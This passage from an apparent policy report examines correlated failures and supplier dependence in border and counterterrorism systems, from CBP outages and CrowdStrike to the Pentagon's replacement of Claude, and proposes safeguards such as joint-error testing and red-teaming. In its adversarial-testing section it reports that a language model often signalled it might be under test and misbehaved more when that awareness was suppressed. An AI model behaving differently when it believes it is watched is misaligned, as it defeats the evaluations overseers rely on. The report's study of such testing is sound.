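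The inspector general warned that dangerous people could have entered but did not identify anyone who had. CBP also screens passenger lists before flights arrive, so it had probably already checked many travellers' names once. After the outage, CBP could in principle have searched its current records for everyone admitted, but it could not check any fingerprints it had not taken.

All 167 airports lost the same checks because they shared TECS, so this was a correlated failure. The response was also brittle, since a busy day turned a software fault into a national stoppage and left officers with old data. The old mainframes restored service because they ran different software without the fault, but they were in the same data centre as the new servers. CBP staff estimated that if that site had gone down, they would have needed three to four weeks to get replacement mainframes running at the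 alternate site.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the new servers and the mainframes are each down 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons. Both would be down together for less than an hour a year. If the building they share also loses power 0.1 per cent of the time, both would be down together for nearly ten hours a year, even though the machines themselves are no less reliable.

CBP reported that the screening application had been available 100 per cent of the time that January, because it attributed the outage to a connected system. An overseer who relied on that figure would have concluded that the application had no outages that month. The inspector general said that staff had been slow to install a relevant security patch, but CBP replied that the patch concerned a different kind of error handling and had played no part in the outage.

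### The same fallback in 2019

CBP had another nationwide outage on 16 August 2019, its third in three years according to Nextgov's *IG* (2020). A database machine had the wrong settings, probably through human error, and delays reached two and a half hours. DHS OIG's *CBP’s Configuration Management Practices Did Not Effectively Prevent System Outage* (2020) found that, because of changes made after 2017, alerts reached the technical staff promptly and improvements to TECS kept the slowdown from becoming a complete failure.

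Officers at the airports were less ready. Some could not find the monthly password for the laptop backup in their email, and others had too few of the USB drives that held its data. CBP did not require training on the backup, so some officers did not know how to open it or use it to screen a passenger. Staff at one airport reported that they could not process any arriving passengers during the outage. Others did not know whether the problem was local or national, although headquarters had a dashboard that would have shown them.

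Everyday use had made CBP better at repairing its main system but not much better at working without it, which takes different preparation. By March 2020, CBP was updating the backup data daily and requiring officers to check their drives and passwords. The inspector general also recommended regular training and tests.

### CrowdStrike

A supplier can cause an outage at many agencies even if they share no data. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its security software. It affected fewer than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024), but many of those belonged to airlines, hospitals and public agencies.

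During the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, some staff at the FBI and the Justice Department could not log in to their computers, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf News. They could still read email on phones and tablets. The Defense Department reported no effect on its operations. GovExec's *Biden briefed on CrowdStrike IT outage as multiple federal systems impacted* (2024) cites an unnamed analyst who said the outage had also affected the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which was helping to coordinate the government's response. Police in Columbus, Ohio, reportedly could not look up law enforcement data or licence plates from their cars.

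At the San Ysidro crossing between Tijuana and San Diego, pedestrians waited three hours to enter the United States. Even drivers CBP had pre-approved as low-risk waited up to 90 minutes, according to OPB (2024). KYMA's *Airlines, banks and hospitals affected by global technology outage* carried a CBP statement that all its applications were working, but Mexico News Daily's *Airport chaos and border bedlam* quoted a woman who said that officers had suddenly been unable to do eye and fingerprint checks. Both could be true if the central applications were running while some computers at the crossing had crashed, or if CBP had restored the checks before issuing the statement.

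CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. Technicians generally had to go to each one and remove a file by hand. By 29 July about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again, according to its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). That figure covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows customers, so it does not show how quickly any particular security agency recovered.

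The outage was a clear correlated failure, but of computers rather than of judgements about who was dangerous. The evidence that counterterrorism is brittle is weaker. Travellers waited longer and some investigators lost the use of their desktop computers, but phones were a workable fallback, and the public accounts do not describe a missed threat. The FBI declined to discuss the effects, so the absence of a reported missed threat may partly reflect secrecy.

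CrowdStrike's product also illustrates Scott Sagan's warning about safeguards. The product needed deep access to each computer to protect it, and that access let a mistake in the product crash the whole computer.

### Europe's Entry/Exit System

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for non-EU visitors on short stays. Border officers record each visitor's face and fingerprints in a central database to detect overstays and people who use more than one identity. The system began operating in stages in October 2025 and was due to cover every external border crossing by April 2026.

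In the summer of 2026 the new EES checks took longer than some airports could manage. *European airports urge EES suspension as delays hit five hours* (Lilley, 2026) reported that airport and airline bodies had called for suspensions before the holiday peak. *NO suspension of new EES immigration rules despite queue complaints* (Corry, 2026) reported that the EU refused to suspend the whole system, although it acknowledged queues at 20 "difficult spots". The EU did allow border authorities to stop collecting biometric data for up to six hours at a time. By August authorities were switching the system off when the number of travellers overwhelmed it, according to *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026).

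The fallback preserved much of the normal border check, since officers could still inspect passports and check them against police databases. But it omitted the biometric checks that could reveal a second identity. A traveller who first visited during a suspension might leave no face or fingerprint record for officers to compare with later.

Predictable suspensions could also help an adversary. If an airport suspended biometric checks for six hours every Saturday morning, a person who arrived at a random time would probably still be checked, because the suspension would cover less than 4 per cent of the week. A person who had noticed the pattern could arrive during those hours. An airport that suspended checks only when queues grew long would be almost as predictable, because holiday timetables are public.

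The legal power to suspend biometric collection expired on 6 September. *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY* (Corry, 2026) cited early reports of average waits of 13 minutes that day, although queues in Prague reached two and a half hours. Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had asked for more time, but Frontex, the EU border agency, had said there would be no extension. Eight days later, *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reported that officials had informally let nine countries delay full checks indefinitely.

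Each suspension ended within hours, but the programme as a whole had not recovered by mid-September. The episode shows that the system could not handle its normal workload at peak times. It is less clear whether it shows brittleness, because these border posts could lawfully drop one check and keep the others. Most delays arose where local staff and equipment could not process people quickly enough, so the episode is not evidence of correlated errors. ETIAS, the planned travel authorisation system, will add another shared system to the same borders.

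### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

A supplier can also get into a dispute with its customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025, and its language model Claude became part of several military systems, including the Maven targeting platform. The two sides then disagreed because Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

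In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department planned to remove the company's products by the end of August. In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that on 11 September, after the deadline, officials were still moving classified work to other models and expected to finish by October.

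According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, but late, because the model was embedded in several systems. 정 put the delay at about two months, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) put it at more than one. The BBC's report came five weeks after the end of August, so the shorter figure fits the dates better. Either way, replacing the model took more than seven months from the designation.

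To replace Claude, the department had to find where its systems used it, test alternatives in classified settings and move each task to a new model. Staff also need to learn where a new model makes mistakes, because reviewers who know the old model's weak points may miss different ones. The public accounts contain no information on whether error rates rose during the change.

The courts have disagreed about whether the department acted lawfully. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" and found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law. It ruled two to one that the department had sufficient grounds to treat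 continued use of Claude as a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The dispute is evidence of dependence, since it shows that an agency may need months to replace a model even when it chooses the date itself. The agency would have far less time if its supplier went bankrupt, suffered a serious security breach or withdrew the model overnight. The dispute is not clearly evidence of correlated failure or brittleness, because Claude kept working during the transition and there is no public report that military operations stopped.

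Using several suppliers would make it easier for an agency to keep working if one withdrew. It would protect less against mistakes the suppliers share. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models from different companies often give the same wrong answers. An agency therefore has to test separately whether its second supplier can take over the work and whether it would catch the first one's errors.

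### The Gaza barrier on 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups broke through the barrier around Gaza in dozens of places. They killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. Israel had finished the roughly 65-kilometre barrier less than two years earlier. It combined a fence with underground sensors, radar, cameras and remote-controlled machine guns.

The border defences showed the same brittleness as the American airports, but on a far larger scale. The attackers used small drones to drop explosives on cameras, remote guns and communications towers. Many of the sensors and weapons shared these towers to exchange signals with their operators, so destroying one could cut off a control room's sensor feeds and disable the guns at the same time. The fallback was troops on the ground, but few were there that holiday morning, and the attackers also overran the headquarters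 of the division responsible for Gaza. The army did not announce until 9 October that it had regained control of all the Israeli communities near the border.

The failure to foresee the attack had a different cause. In summaries of its inquiries published in February 2025, the Israeli military found that its leaders had believed Hamas was deterred and preferred economic benefits to war. The military had prepared for a raid through a handful of places rather than an invasion through dozens. Intelligence officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a mass attack, which Israelis called Jericho Wall, but the military had treated it as unrealistic. The Israeli Security Agency (ISA) published its own summary a week later and acknowledged that it too had failed to ensure that Israel prepared for the threat described in the plan.

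More signs appeared during the night before the attack, including the activation of dozens of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Senior officers discussed the signs and judged that they probably had a harmless explanation, such as an exercise. The published summaries do not identify an algorithm that dismissed them.

An assumption can lead an officer to dismiss warning signs even when the sensors are good, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an officer puts the chance of a mass attack on any given night at one in 1,000, then sees signs that are 20 times as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. The officer should now put the chance at about 2 per cent. An officer who had started at 5 per cent would put it at 51 per cent after seeing the same signs. If the army and the ISA both start from one in 1,000, that belief is a component they have in common, and asking the second agency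 adds little protection because it will probably dismiss the signs for the same reason.

Those who put more weight on technology argue that the barrier encouraged this belief and made it seem safe. Both the military and the ISA found that Israel had relied too heavily on the barrier. Israeli officials told The New York Times soon after the attack that commanders had trusted remote surveillance enough to move troops elsewhere. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that some officers blamed Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, for prioritizing engineering and AI over analysts who challenged their superiors.

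The opposing view is that the technology and the people who watched its output provided useful warnings that commanders rejected. Soldiers who monitored the border cameras said they had reported unusual training near the fence. The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200 warned that a Hamas exercise closely followed the Jericho Wall plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. In November 2025, a panel reviewing the military's inquiries, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, concluded that the main failure was the military's mistaken picture of Hamas.

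The evidence suggests that the warning was missed mainly because of human assumptions. More cameras would probably have given commanders more reports to explain away. Reliance on technology played a larger part in the collapse that followed, because confidence in the barrier helped justify keeping so few troops behind it. The two causes also reinforced each other, since commanders who thought a mass attack impossible had little reason to consider what would happen if the cameras and remote guns all failed at once.

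These conclusions come largely from institutions that investigated themselves. An organisation can more easily accept that everyone shared a mistaken belief than that named officers were negligent, and the military and the ISA each had reasons to blame the other or the government. Israel had not set up an independent state commission of inquiry by the end of 2025. Such a commission could compare the agencies' original records and question political leaders. The ISA's inquiry also blamed those leaders' policy of keeping Gaza quiet for letting Hamas grow stronger.

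## Technical and organisational safeguards, and the evidence for them

The sensors and remote guns on the Gaza barrier depended on the same communications towers, and the two sets of computers behind the US border checks stood in the same building. An agency can fix weaknesses like these in advance only if somebody has worked out what each check depends on.

### Listing common components

To make such a list, each agency records the supplier, database, model, training data, screening rules, network and building behind every check it runs. A central office combines the records and looks for components that support more than one check. It has to trace each component back through several layers of sources, because a bank that recorded only the name World-Check would not have known that the database drew on Wikipedia. An analyst who found a watchlist entry and a high risk score for the same man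 could use the list to see whether both came from the same phone records.

Financial regulators have begun to identify and oversee critical technology suppliers. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities collected these registers and used them to decide which suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported that they designated 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and the London Stock Exchange Group. The authorities can now examine how these companies report incidents, use subcontractors and protect their systems, according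 to Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third Party Providers* (2025).

Britain moved more slowly. HM Treasury (2024) traces its rules for critical third parties to a 2021 warning from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability. The Treasury designated the first critical third parties, units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, in July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes that Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury six months earlier to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

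The registers are therefore a working model, but the supervision is largely untested. It began in the EU only in 2026, with about 30 supervisors, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. It focuses on whether a service is secure and stays available, so inspecting the incident reports and subcontractors of the London Stock Exchange Group, which now owns World-Check, would not reveal that World-Check had wrongly listed a mosque under terrorism.

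Counterterrorism agencies would also have to adapt the model because many of their common components are government databases, which rules for outside suppliers would not cover. Examples are the watchlist and the target database that still labelled the Minab school as military. The agencies would have to classify a complete list of components, since it would show an adversary what to attack, and few people could then check it for gaps.

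Even a complete list does not show how often two checks fail together. The measurements of language models showed that systems with no announced connection can make nearly identical errors, and that systems with a shared component can fail together less often than systems without one.

### Testing for joint errors

An agency can measure joint errors by running the same known cases through every check and counting the cases that more than one check misses. If two checks miss F₁ and F₂ of T cases, and their errors are independent, the expected number of joint misses is F₁ × F₂ / T. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used this formula to compare programs written by AI in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*.

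Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases it knows to be real threats, and each of two checks misses 100 of them. If the checks' errors were independent, we would expect both to miss 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 of the same cases, but the agency finds that both missed 55.

| Result | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks caught the threat | 810 | 855 |
| Only the first check missed it | 90 | 45 |
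| Only the second check missed it | 90 | 45 |
| Both checks missed it | 10 | 55 |

If the errors were independent, the number of joint misses would usually fall between about 4 and 16, so 55 is strong evidence that they are correlated. The correlation, r, is 0.5 by the formula given earlier for joint misses. The second check catches 45 of the 100 threats that the first one missed. A buyer who assumed independence would have expected it to catch 90. Testing each check separately would not reveal the correlation, because each would still have a miss rate of 10 per cent.

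The agency should run the test under normal working conditions and include the human reviewers, without telling them which cases are tests. It should also run harmless cases to see whether the checks wrongly flag the same people, and repeat both tests whenever a supplier updates a model.

Finding enough cases is the main difficulty. If an agency has only 20 known plotters and each check misses two, both checks would miss the same plotter by chance about one time in five, so a single shared miss would mean little. Agencies can add invented cases, such as fictitious travellers with altered documents. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. However, invented cases test only the tricks their creators thought of.

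A high count of joint misses also does not identify their cause. Both checks may share a component, or some cases may be hard, as Jo and colleagues found with exam questions. Nogueira and colleagues partly dealt with this by analysing ordinary and unusual inputs separately. An agency could separate clear photographs from blurred ones, or common names from rare ones. If the joint misses all involve blurred photographs, better cameras may reduce them more than a change of supplier would.

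Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish that failures are independent in extremely reliable systems. If two checks each miss one case in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same case about once in a million, and an agency would need millions of cases to confirm that rate. Independence is much easier to test in screening systems that miss a tenth of threats or more, provided the agency has enough cases.

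### Different models, data and suppliers

If two checks fail together, the obvious remedy is to replace one of them with something different. Software engineers have tried this since the 1970s with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight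 and Leveson then ran a million more tests on all the programs.

Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Going by the published statistics, that is about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers.

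Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misstated what they had done.

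A recent repetition, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), supports them. It gave the same task to AI coding agents and obtained 48 programs that passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using different programming languages often did not prevent shared failures, since 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faults came from two of the 15 launch conditions, where many programs calculated the wrong kind of circle.

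Majority voting among three programs still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, a single bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the average before voting was only 173. Voting therefore worked very well against one unusually bad program but much less well against a mistake that most of the voters shared.

Nogueira and colleagues found a similar limit with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the improvement possible with independent errors. When the same model wrote all five programs, the figure was only 24 per cent. Changing a model's instructions made almost no difference, so an agency that runs one model with several differently worded prompts gets very little independence.

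Different models may still learn from the same data. If those data contain no example of a rare group, all the models may misjudge it, and Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models then gives "false security". Retraining on the same data can correct errors that come from random choices during training, but correcting errors caused by missing examples requires separate data.

An agency that cannot get more data can split what it has and train one model on each half. Cohen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, two such models fail together less often than two copies of a single model trained on all the data, even though each is weaker alone. One condition is that at least one of the rules the model could learn is always right, which is doubtful for human behaviour. The method also needs enough examples. The National Security Agency had seven known couriers for SKYNET,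 so splitting them would have left three for one model and four for the other.

An agency must also decide what to do when the systems disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. An air force has a similar safe option, because it can hold fire while someone investigates. A border officer has no such option, because stopping a traveller may harm an innocent person and admitting the traveller may let in an attacker. For border checks, disagreement is most useful as a reason for careful human review.

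### Human review that can change the outcome

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways to improve human review. Reviewers can form their own judgement before they see the recommendation, and record their reasons whether or not they agree with it. Managers can keep the workload low enough for reviewers to think, and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed with the recommendation to check for rubber-stamping.

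If reviewers must record reasons only when they disagree with a flag, agreeing is easier. If they must also justify agreement, they have to point to something in the file, such as a matching scar or birth date. This works only if the file contains the evidence behind the flag. Staff at San Francisco airport did not have that evidence when they found Rahinah Ibrahim on the no-fly list.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested whether withholding an AI's recommendation changes how people judge evidence. They asked 290 people to decide whether sets of 16 words, including some misleading words, contained a particular theme. Some participants worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and others could use AI tools to explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

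People who received recommendations required less evidence before saying the theme was present. The shift was largest among those who also received an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation required about as much evidence as those who worked alone.

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so the design changed the kind of errors people made more than the number. Participants who worked alone were also strongly inclined to answer no, so accepting less evidence was not necessarily a mistake in this task. For an officer deciding whether a face match justifies an arrest, a lower standard would mean more wrongful arrests and fewer missed suspects. An agency should set that standard deliberately rather than let it be a side effect of screen layout.

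Reviewers took 48.5 seconds per decision without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds with one. An agency with 30 reviewers who use recommendations would therefore need about 50 to handle the same number of files without them. Even with the extra staff, a careful reviewer can make the results worse. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) found that people in face-matching experiments overruled many of the system's correct decisions, which limited the accuracy of the human-machine team. Agencies need to measure the accuracy of reviewers as well as the software, and to choose people who are good at the task.

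Reviewers can't easily judge a file before learning that it was flagged if they receive only flagged files. An agency can solve this by mixing flagged files with randomly chosen ones, a method that could also have tested Israel's lone-attacker tool. It can also insert flags that it knows to be wrong. If reviewers accepted 8 of 100 such flags, their true acceptance rate would probably be between 4 and 15 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether they are catching wrong flags.

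Giving reviewers the final say does not by itself stop them from relying too heavily on an algorithm. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which operators with that authority still did so. An agency can make a reviewer's refusal effective by requiring that it stop the action until a named superior reads the evidence and overrules it in writing. The EU court's passenger-data judgment similarly gives the reviewer's conclusion precedence over the automated match. Managers also need to accept that some refusals will be wrong, or reviewers will learn that agreeing with the algorithm is safer for their careers.

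### Corrections and expiry dates

A reviewer at one agency can reject a false entry while ten other agencies continue to use it. To prevent this, each entry needs an identifier, the name of the office that created it, the reason for it, the date and a log of every system that received a copy. When the office corrects the entry, it notifies each recipient, which must change its own copy and confirm the change. Any copy without a confirmation stays on an overdue list.

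The office also has to trace decisions that others made because of the entry, such as a visa refusal or a closed bank account. Deleting a record from a database does not remove what a machine learning model has already learned from it. The agency may have to retrain the model without the record, and can do so only if it knows which records it used for training.

The evidence for correction tracking comes mostly from cases where it was missing. In Ibrahim's case, a judge had to order agencies to search their databases for traces of a form that an agent had filled in nine years earlier. Meta restored posts one at a time as users won their appeals, while the cartoon that had triggered the removals stayed in its image bank. These cases show the harm that missing records can cause, but not how many errors a tracking system would catch.

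An expiry date removes entries that were once justified but no longer are. In 2009, auditors at three FBI field offices found unjustified entries that had stayed on the watchlist about three years too long on average. If entries had to be renewed every year, an unjustified one would stay at most a year too long, and about six months on average. Reviewing 1.1 million people a year at 15 minutes each would take 275,000 hours, the work of about 160 full-time staff.

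Staff could easily turn the review into a formality by renewing hundreds of names at once, because nobody wants to be responsible for removing a future attacker. But if entries were deleted automatically, a patient plotter could wait for theirs to expire. What happens after a missed deadline should therefore depend on how the agency uses the record. An overdue watchlist entry might still lead to an extra search but no longer stop someone from boarding. An overdue target record should block a strike until someone has looked at the site again. A warning alone may not be enough, because commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

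### Practised fallback and replaceable suppliers

The 2019 outage at US airports showed that a fallback works only if staff have practised it. In a useful drill, managers switch off the normal system for one shift, give staff the backup data they would have in a real outage, and record how long each check takes and what staff miss.

A drill should not lower security while it runs. The agency can keep the normal system running but hide its results from the officers, and have a supervisor step in if it flags someone the officers have cleared. Because the officers and the software judge the same travellers separately, the drill also provides cases for a joint-error test. Regular unaided work seems sensible given the Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies, but neither tested whether a particular schedule of practice preserves skill.

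Manual processing is slow, and the delays it causes outlast the outage. Suppose 900 travellers arrive each hour at a border post that can process 1,000 an hour with its system and 400 by hand. After a four-hour outage, 2,000 people are waiting. When the system returns, the post can shorten the queue by only 100 people an hour, so clearing it takes 20 hours unless fewer people arrive. The agency therefore has to decide in advance whether it will delay flights, bring in more staff or drop some checks. If it drops checks, it should vary which ones, so that an adversary cannot predict them.

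Someone also needs the authority to start the fallback. The 2017 outage at the US border lasted longer because staff kept restarting servers instead of switching to the old mainframes. *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal by the defence analyst Branko Ruzic, argues that military units need similar rules for AI, so that commanders know when they may switch a system off, how to return to manual work and how to save the records investigators will need.

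Replacing a supplier takes longer than switching to a backup. The Pentagon needed more than seven months to replace Claude, even though it set the timetable itself. A contract can shorten the process if it gives the agency its own data in a usable format, requires the supplier to keep working during a handover and lets the agency connect a competing product for tests. The agency also needs its own test cases to find out quickly whether the replacement makes different mistakes. Keeping a second supplier ready costs money every year, and the contract will not help if no other company can do the work.

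### Adversarial testing with the power to stop a system

Testing a system on known cases shows how it handles past threats, but not how it handles someone who is trying to evade it. In an adversarial test, a team takes that role. It might change the spelling of a name, alter a photograph, send harmless travellers to learn what triggers a search, or try to insert a false entry in a database. The team records what worked, the developers fix the weaknesses, and the team tries again.

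In 2015, undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, according to ABC News. The testers knew the procedures better than most terrorists would, so a real attacker would probably have succeeded less often. But the tests exposed a problem that counts of weapons found could not, because those counts leave out every weapon that got through.

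Testing has little effect if managers can ignore the results. An article in Small Wars Journal reports that US military program managers can acknowledge a testing team's findings and still deploy a system by declaring the risk acceptable. The article proposes giving the team formal authority to block deployment, which it says cybersecurity teams already have. It offers no data comparing teams with and without this authority, so its argument depends on the reasonable expectation that managers facing a deadline will give too little weight to bad results.

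The team also needs a standard that everyone has agreed on before the test. Otherwise, people will argue about whether each failure matters. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have weakened established safety engineering by using terms such as "red-teaming" more loosely. They contrast this with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an explicit upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. They also think democratic institutions should set such limits, and engineers should only measure whether a system meets them. For a screening system, the standard might be that no more than one tester in ten gets past all the checks.

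Language models pose a further problem because they may behave differently when they appear to be under test. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, indicated in more than 80 per cent of some evaluations that it might be in a test. The model misbehaved more often when its developer, Anthropic, suppressed the parts of it associated with that awareness. A good result before deployment is therefore weaker evidence for language models than for a simple name-matching program, so the agency needs to keep testing them in ordinary use.

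Critics of a veto object that testing slows an agency down while its adversaries keep moving. Small Wars Journal argues that a few weeks of tests delay an agency less than the months of disruption after a fatal mistake, and cites the American Patriot missile battery that shot down a British Tornado aircraft in 2003, killing both crew members. This argument is persuasive for a new targeting system, but less so for an urgent repair to a system already in use, because a delay leaves the known fault in place. For repairs, the agency could install the change on a few machines first and let the team block wider installation.

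### When the safeguards conflict

Using a different system for the second check can mean accepting a less accurate one. Suppose an agency's best system misses 10 per cent of threats. A second copy would miss the same people, so the pair would still miss 10 per cent. A weaker system that misses 15 per cent would be a better second check if the correlation between the two systems' errors were 0.5, because the pair would then miss about 7 per cent. But if the same money could reduce the best system's own miss rate to 6 per cent, the agency would do better to improve that system and use it alone, and would probably flag fewer harmless people too.

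Nogueira and colleagues' results show the same conflict. Groups of five programs from a single model gained less from voting than mixed groups did, but they were right more often (94 per cent of the time, compared with 91), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the single-model groups. An agency therefore needs to know how accurate each system is and how correlated the systems are before it pays for variety. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that language models have made this much cheaper. Language models have not reduced the cost of collecting separate data or training more reviewers.

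Separate systems can also recreate the problem agencies had before 2001, when each held information the others needed. Lowrance and Pfaff, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Disrupt Terrorist Operations*, point out that screening software selected ten of the 19 hijackers on 11 September, but airlines only held their luggage until they had boarded. Some of the hijackers' carry-on bags also set off alarms, but security staff found nothing suspicious.

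Lowrance and Pfaff propose that separate AI models each monitor one source, such as travel records, financial transactions or camera footage, and that a generative AI model combine their warnings. This could connect signals that look harmless on their own, but they do not test the design. Every warning would also pass through the generative model, so if it regularly dismissed one kind, the separate models would offer no protection against that error.

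Agencies can keep some of the benefit of both approaches by sharing evidence more freely than conclusions. Analysts at two agencies could read the same records, and the source of each, and write down their judgements before seeing each other's or the upper model's. This would take too long for every traveller, but the agencies could do it for the most serious cases and for a random sample of the warnings the upper model dismissed.

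## Outside oversight and redress

Outsiders are most useful when they have information the agency didn't use. Two analysts who judge a case separately still work from government records, while the suspect may know something those records lack, such as where he was on the day an informant claimed to have met him. Judges and auditors can also question a standard that every agency accepts. Secrecy removes much of the advantage of outside review, because a judge who reads only the agency's summary will tend to repeat its conclusion, and people can't correct a record they don't know exists.

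### How a traveller challenges a watchlist entry

The main American procedure is the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes how it works for US persons.

| Step | What happens | What the applicant learns |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The traveller reports a delay, a refused boarding or repeated searches | Nothing yet |
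| Review | If the watchlist is involved, the Threat Screening Center consults the agencies behind the entry and keeps, changes or removes it | Nothing yet |
| Reply | DHS TRIP sends a letter, sometimes with a number to use when booking flights | Perhaps that staff have made any necessary changes, but usually not whether the person was listed |
| Request for reasons (no-fly list only) | A US person who was refused boarding asks for more information | Confirmation of the listing and, where possible, the reasons |
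| Appeal (no-fly list only) | The head of TSA keeps, downgrades or removes the listing, or sends the case back to the center | The decision |

US persons sent DHS TRIP about 20,000 complaints between December 2021 and September 2023, and 289 of them involved the watchlist. In 21 of those cases, staff had confused the traveller with someone on the list. The other 268 people were listed. The center removed 88 of them, moved nine to a less restrictive list and left 171 where they were. A removal does not prove that the original entry was wrong, because new information may have arrived since.

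Just Security cites the Oversight Board's finding that, of 268 listed Americans who complained, the government removed about a third from the list. The Board's total matches GAO's, which suggests that both counted the same cases, so their figures should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

Only nine people asked why they were on the no-fly list. By the end of September 2023 the government had downgraded one of them, and the other eight cases were still open. One person appealed unsuccessfully.

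Complainants rarely achieve more through other routes. Agencies typically answer freedom of information requests by neither confirming nor denying that a record exists, and ombudsmen send complainants back to DHS TRIP. A lawsuit can speed up the review. If the plaintiff has also filed a complaint with DHS TRIP, the agencies have ten days to send the center any relevant updates, whereas GAO found that ordinary complaints had no overall time limit.

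GAO made 24 recommendations to seven agencies, including deadlines for redress and a yearly review of the US persons whom the National Counterterrorism Center had nominated. The agencies agreed to all of them but had completed only one by August 2025. GAO had issued the restricted version of its report only five months earlier, so this is weak evidence that they were resisting. Outsiders cannot track all of the progress because GAO withheld four recommendations that agencies considered sensitive.

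### Whether notice helps terrorists

The government says that revealing a person's watchlist status could expose its sources and methods. A suspect who learned of an investigation might also change phones, warn associates or destroy evidence. That risk is a good reason for silence while an investigation is active, but a weaker one for never telling someone whose case closed years ago.

In January 2025 the Oversight Board proposed a limited exception under which the government would tell Americans whether they were on the selectee list if staff had repeatedly sent them for extra screening and they complained. Beth Williams, a Republican member, objected that notice could help terrorists. Other members replied that these travellers could already infer that they were listed, according to the Board's own summary (PCLOB, 2025).

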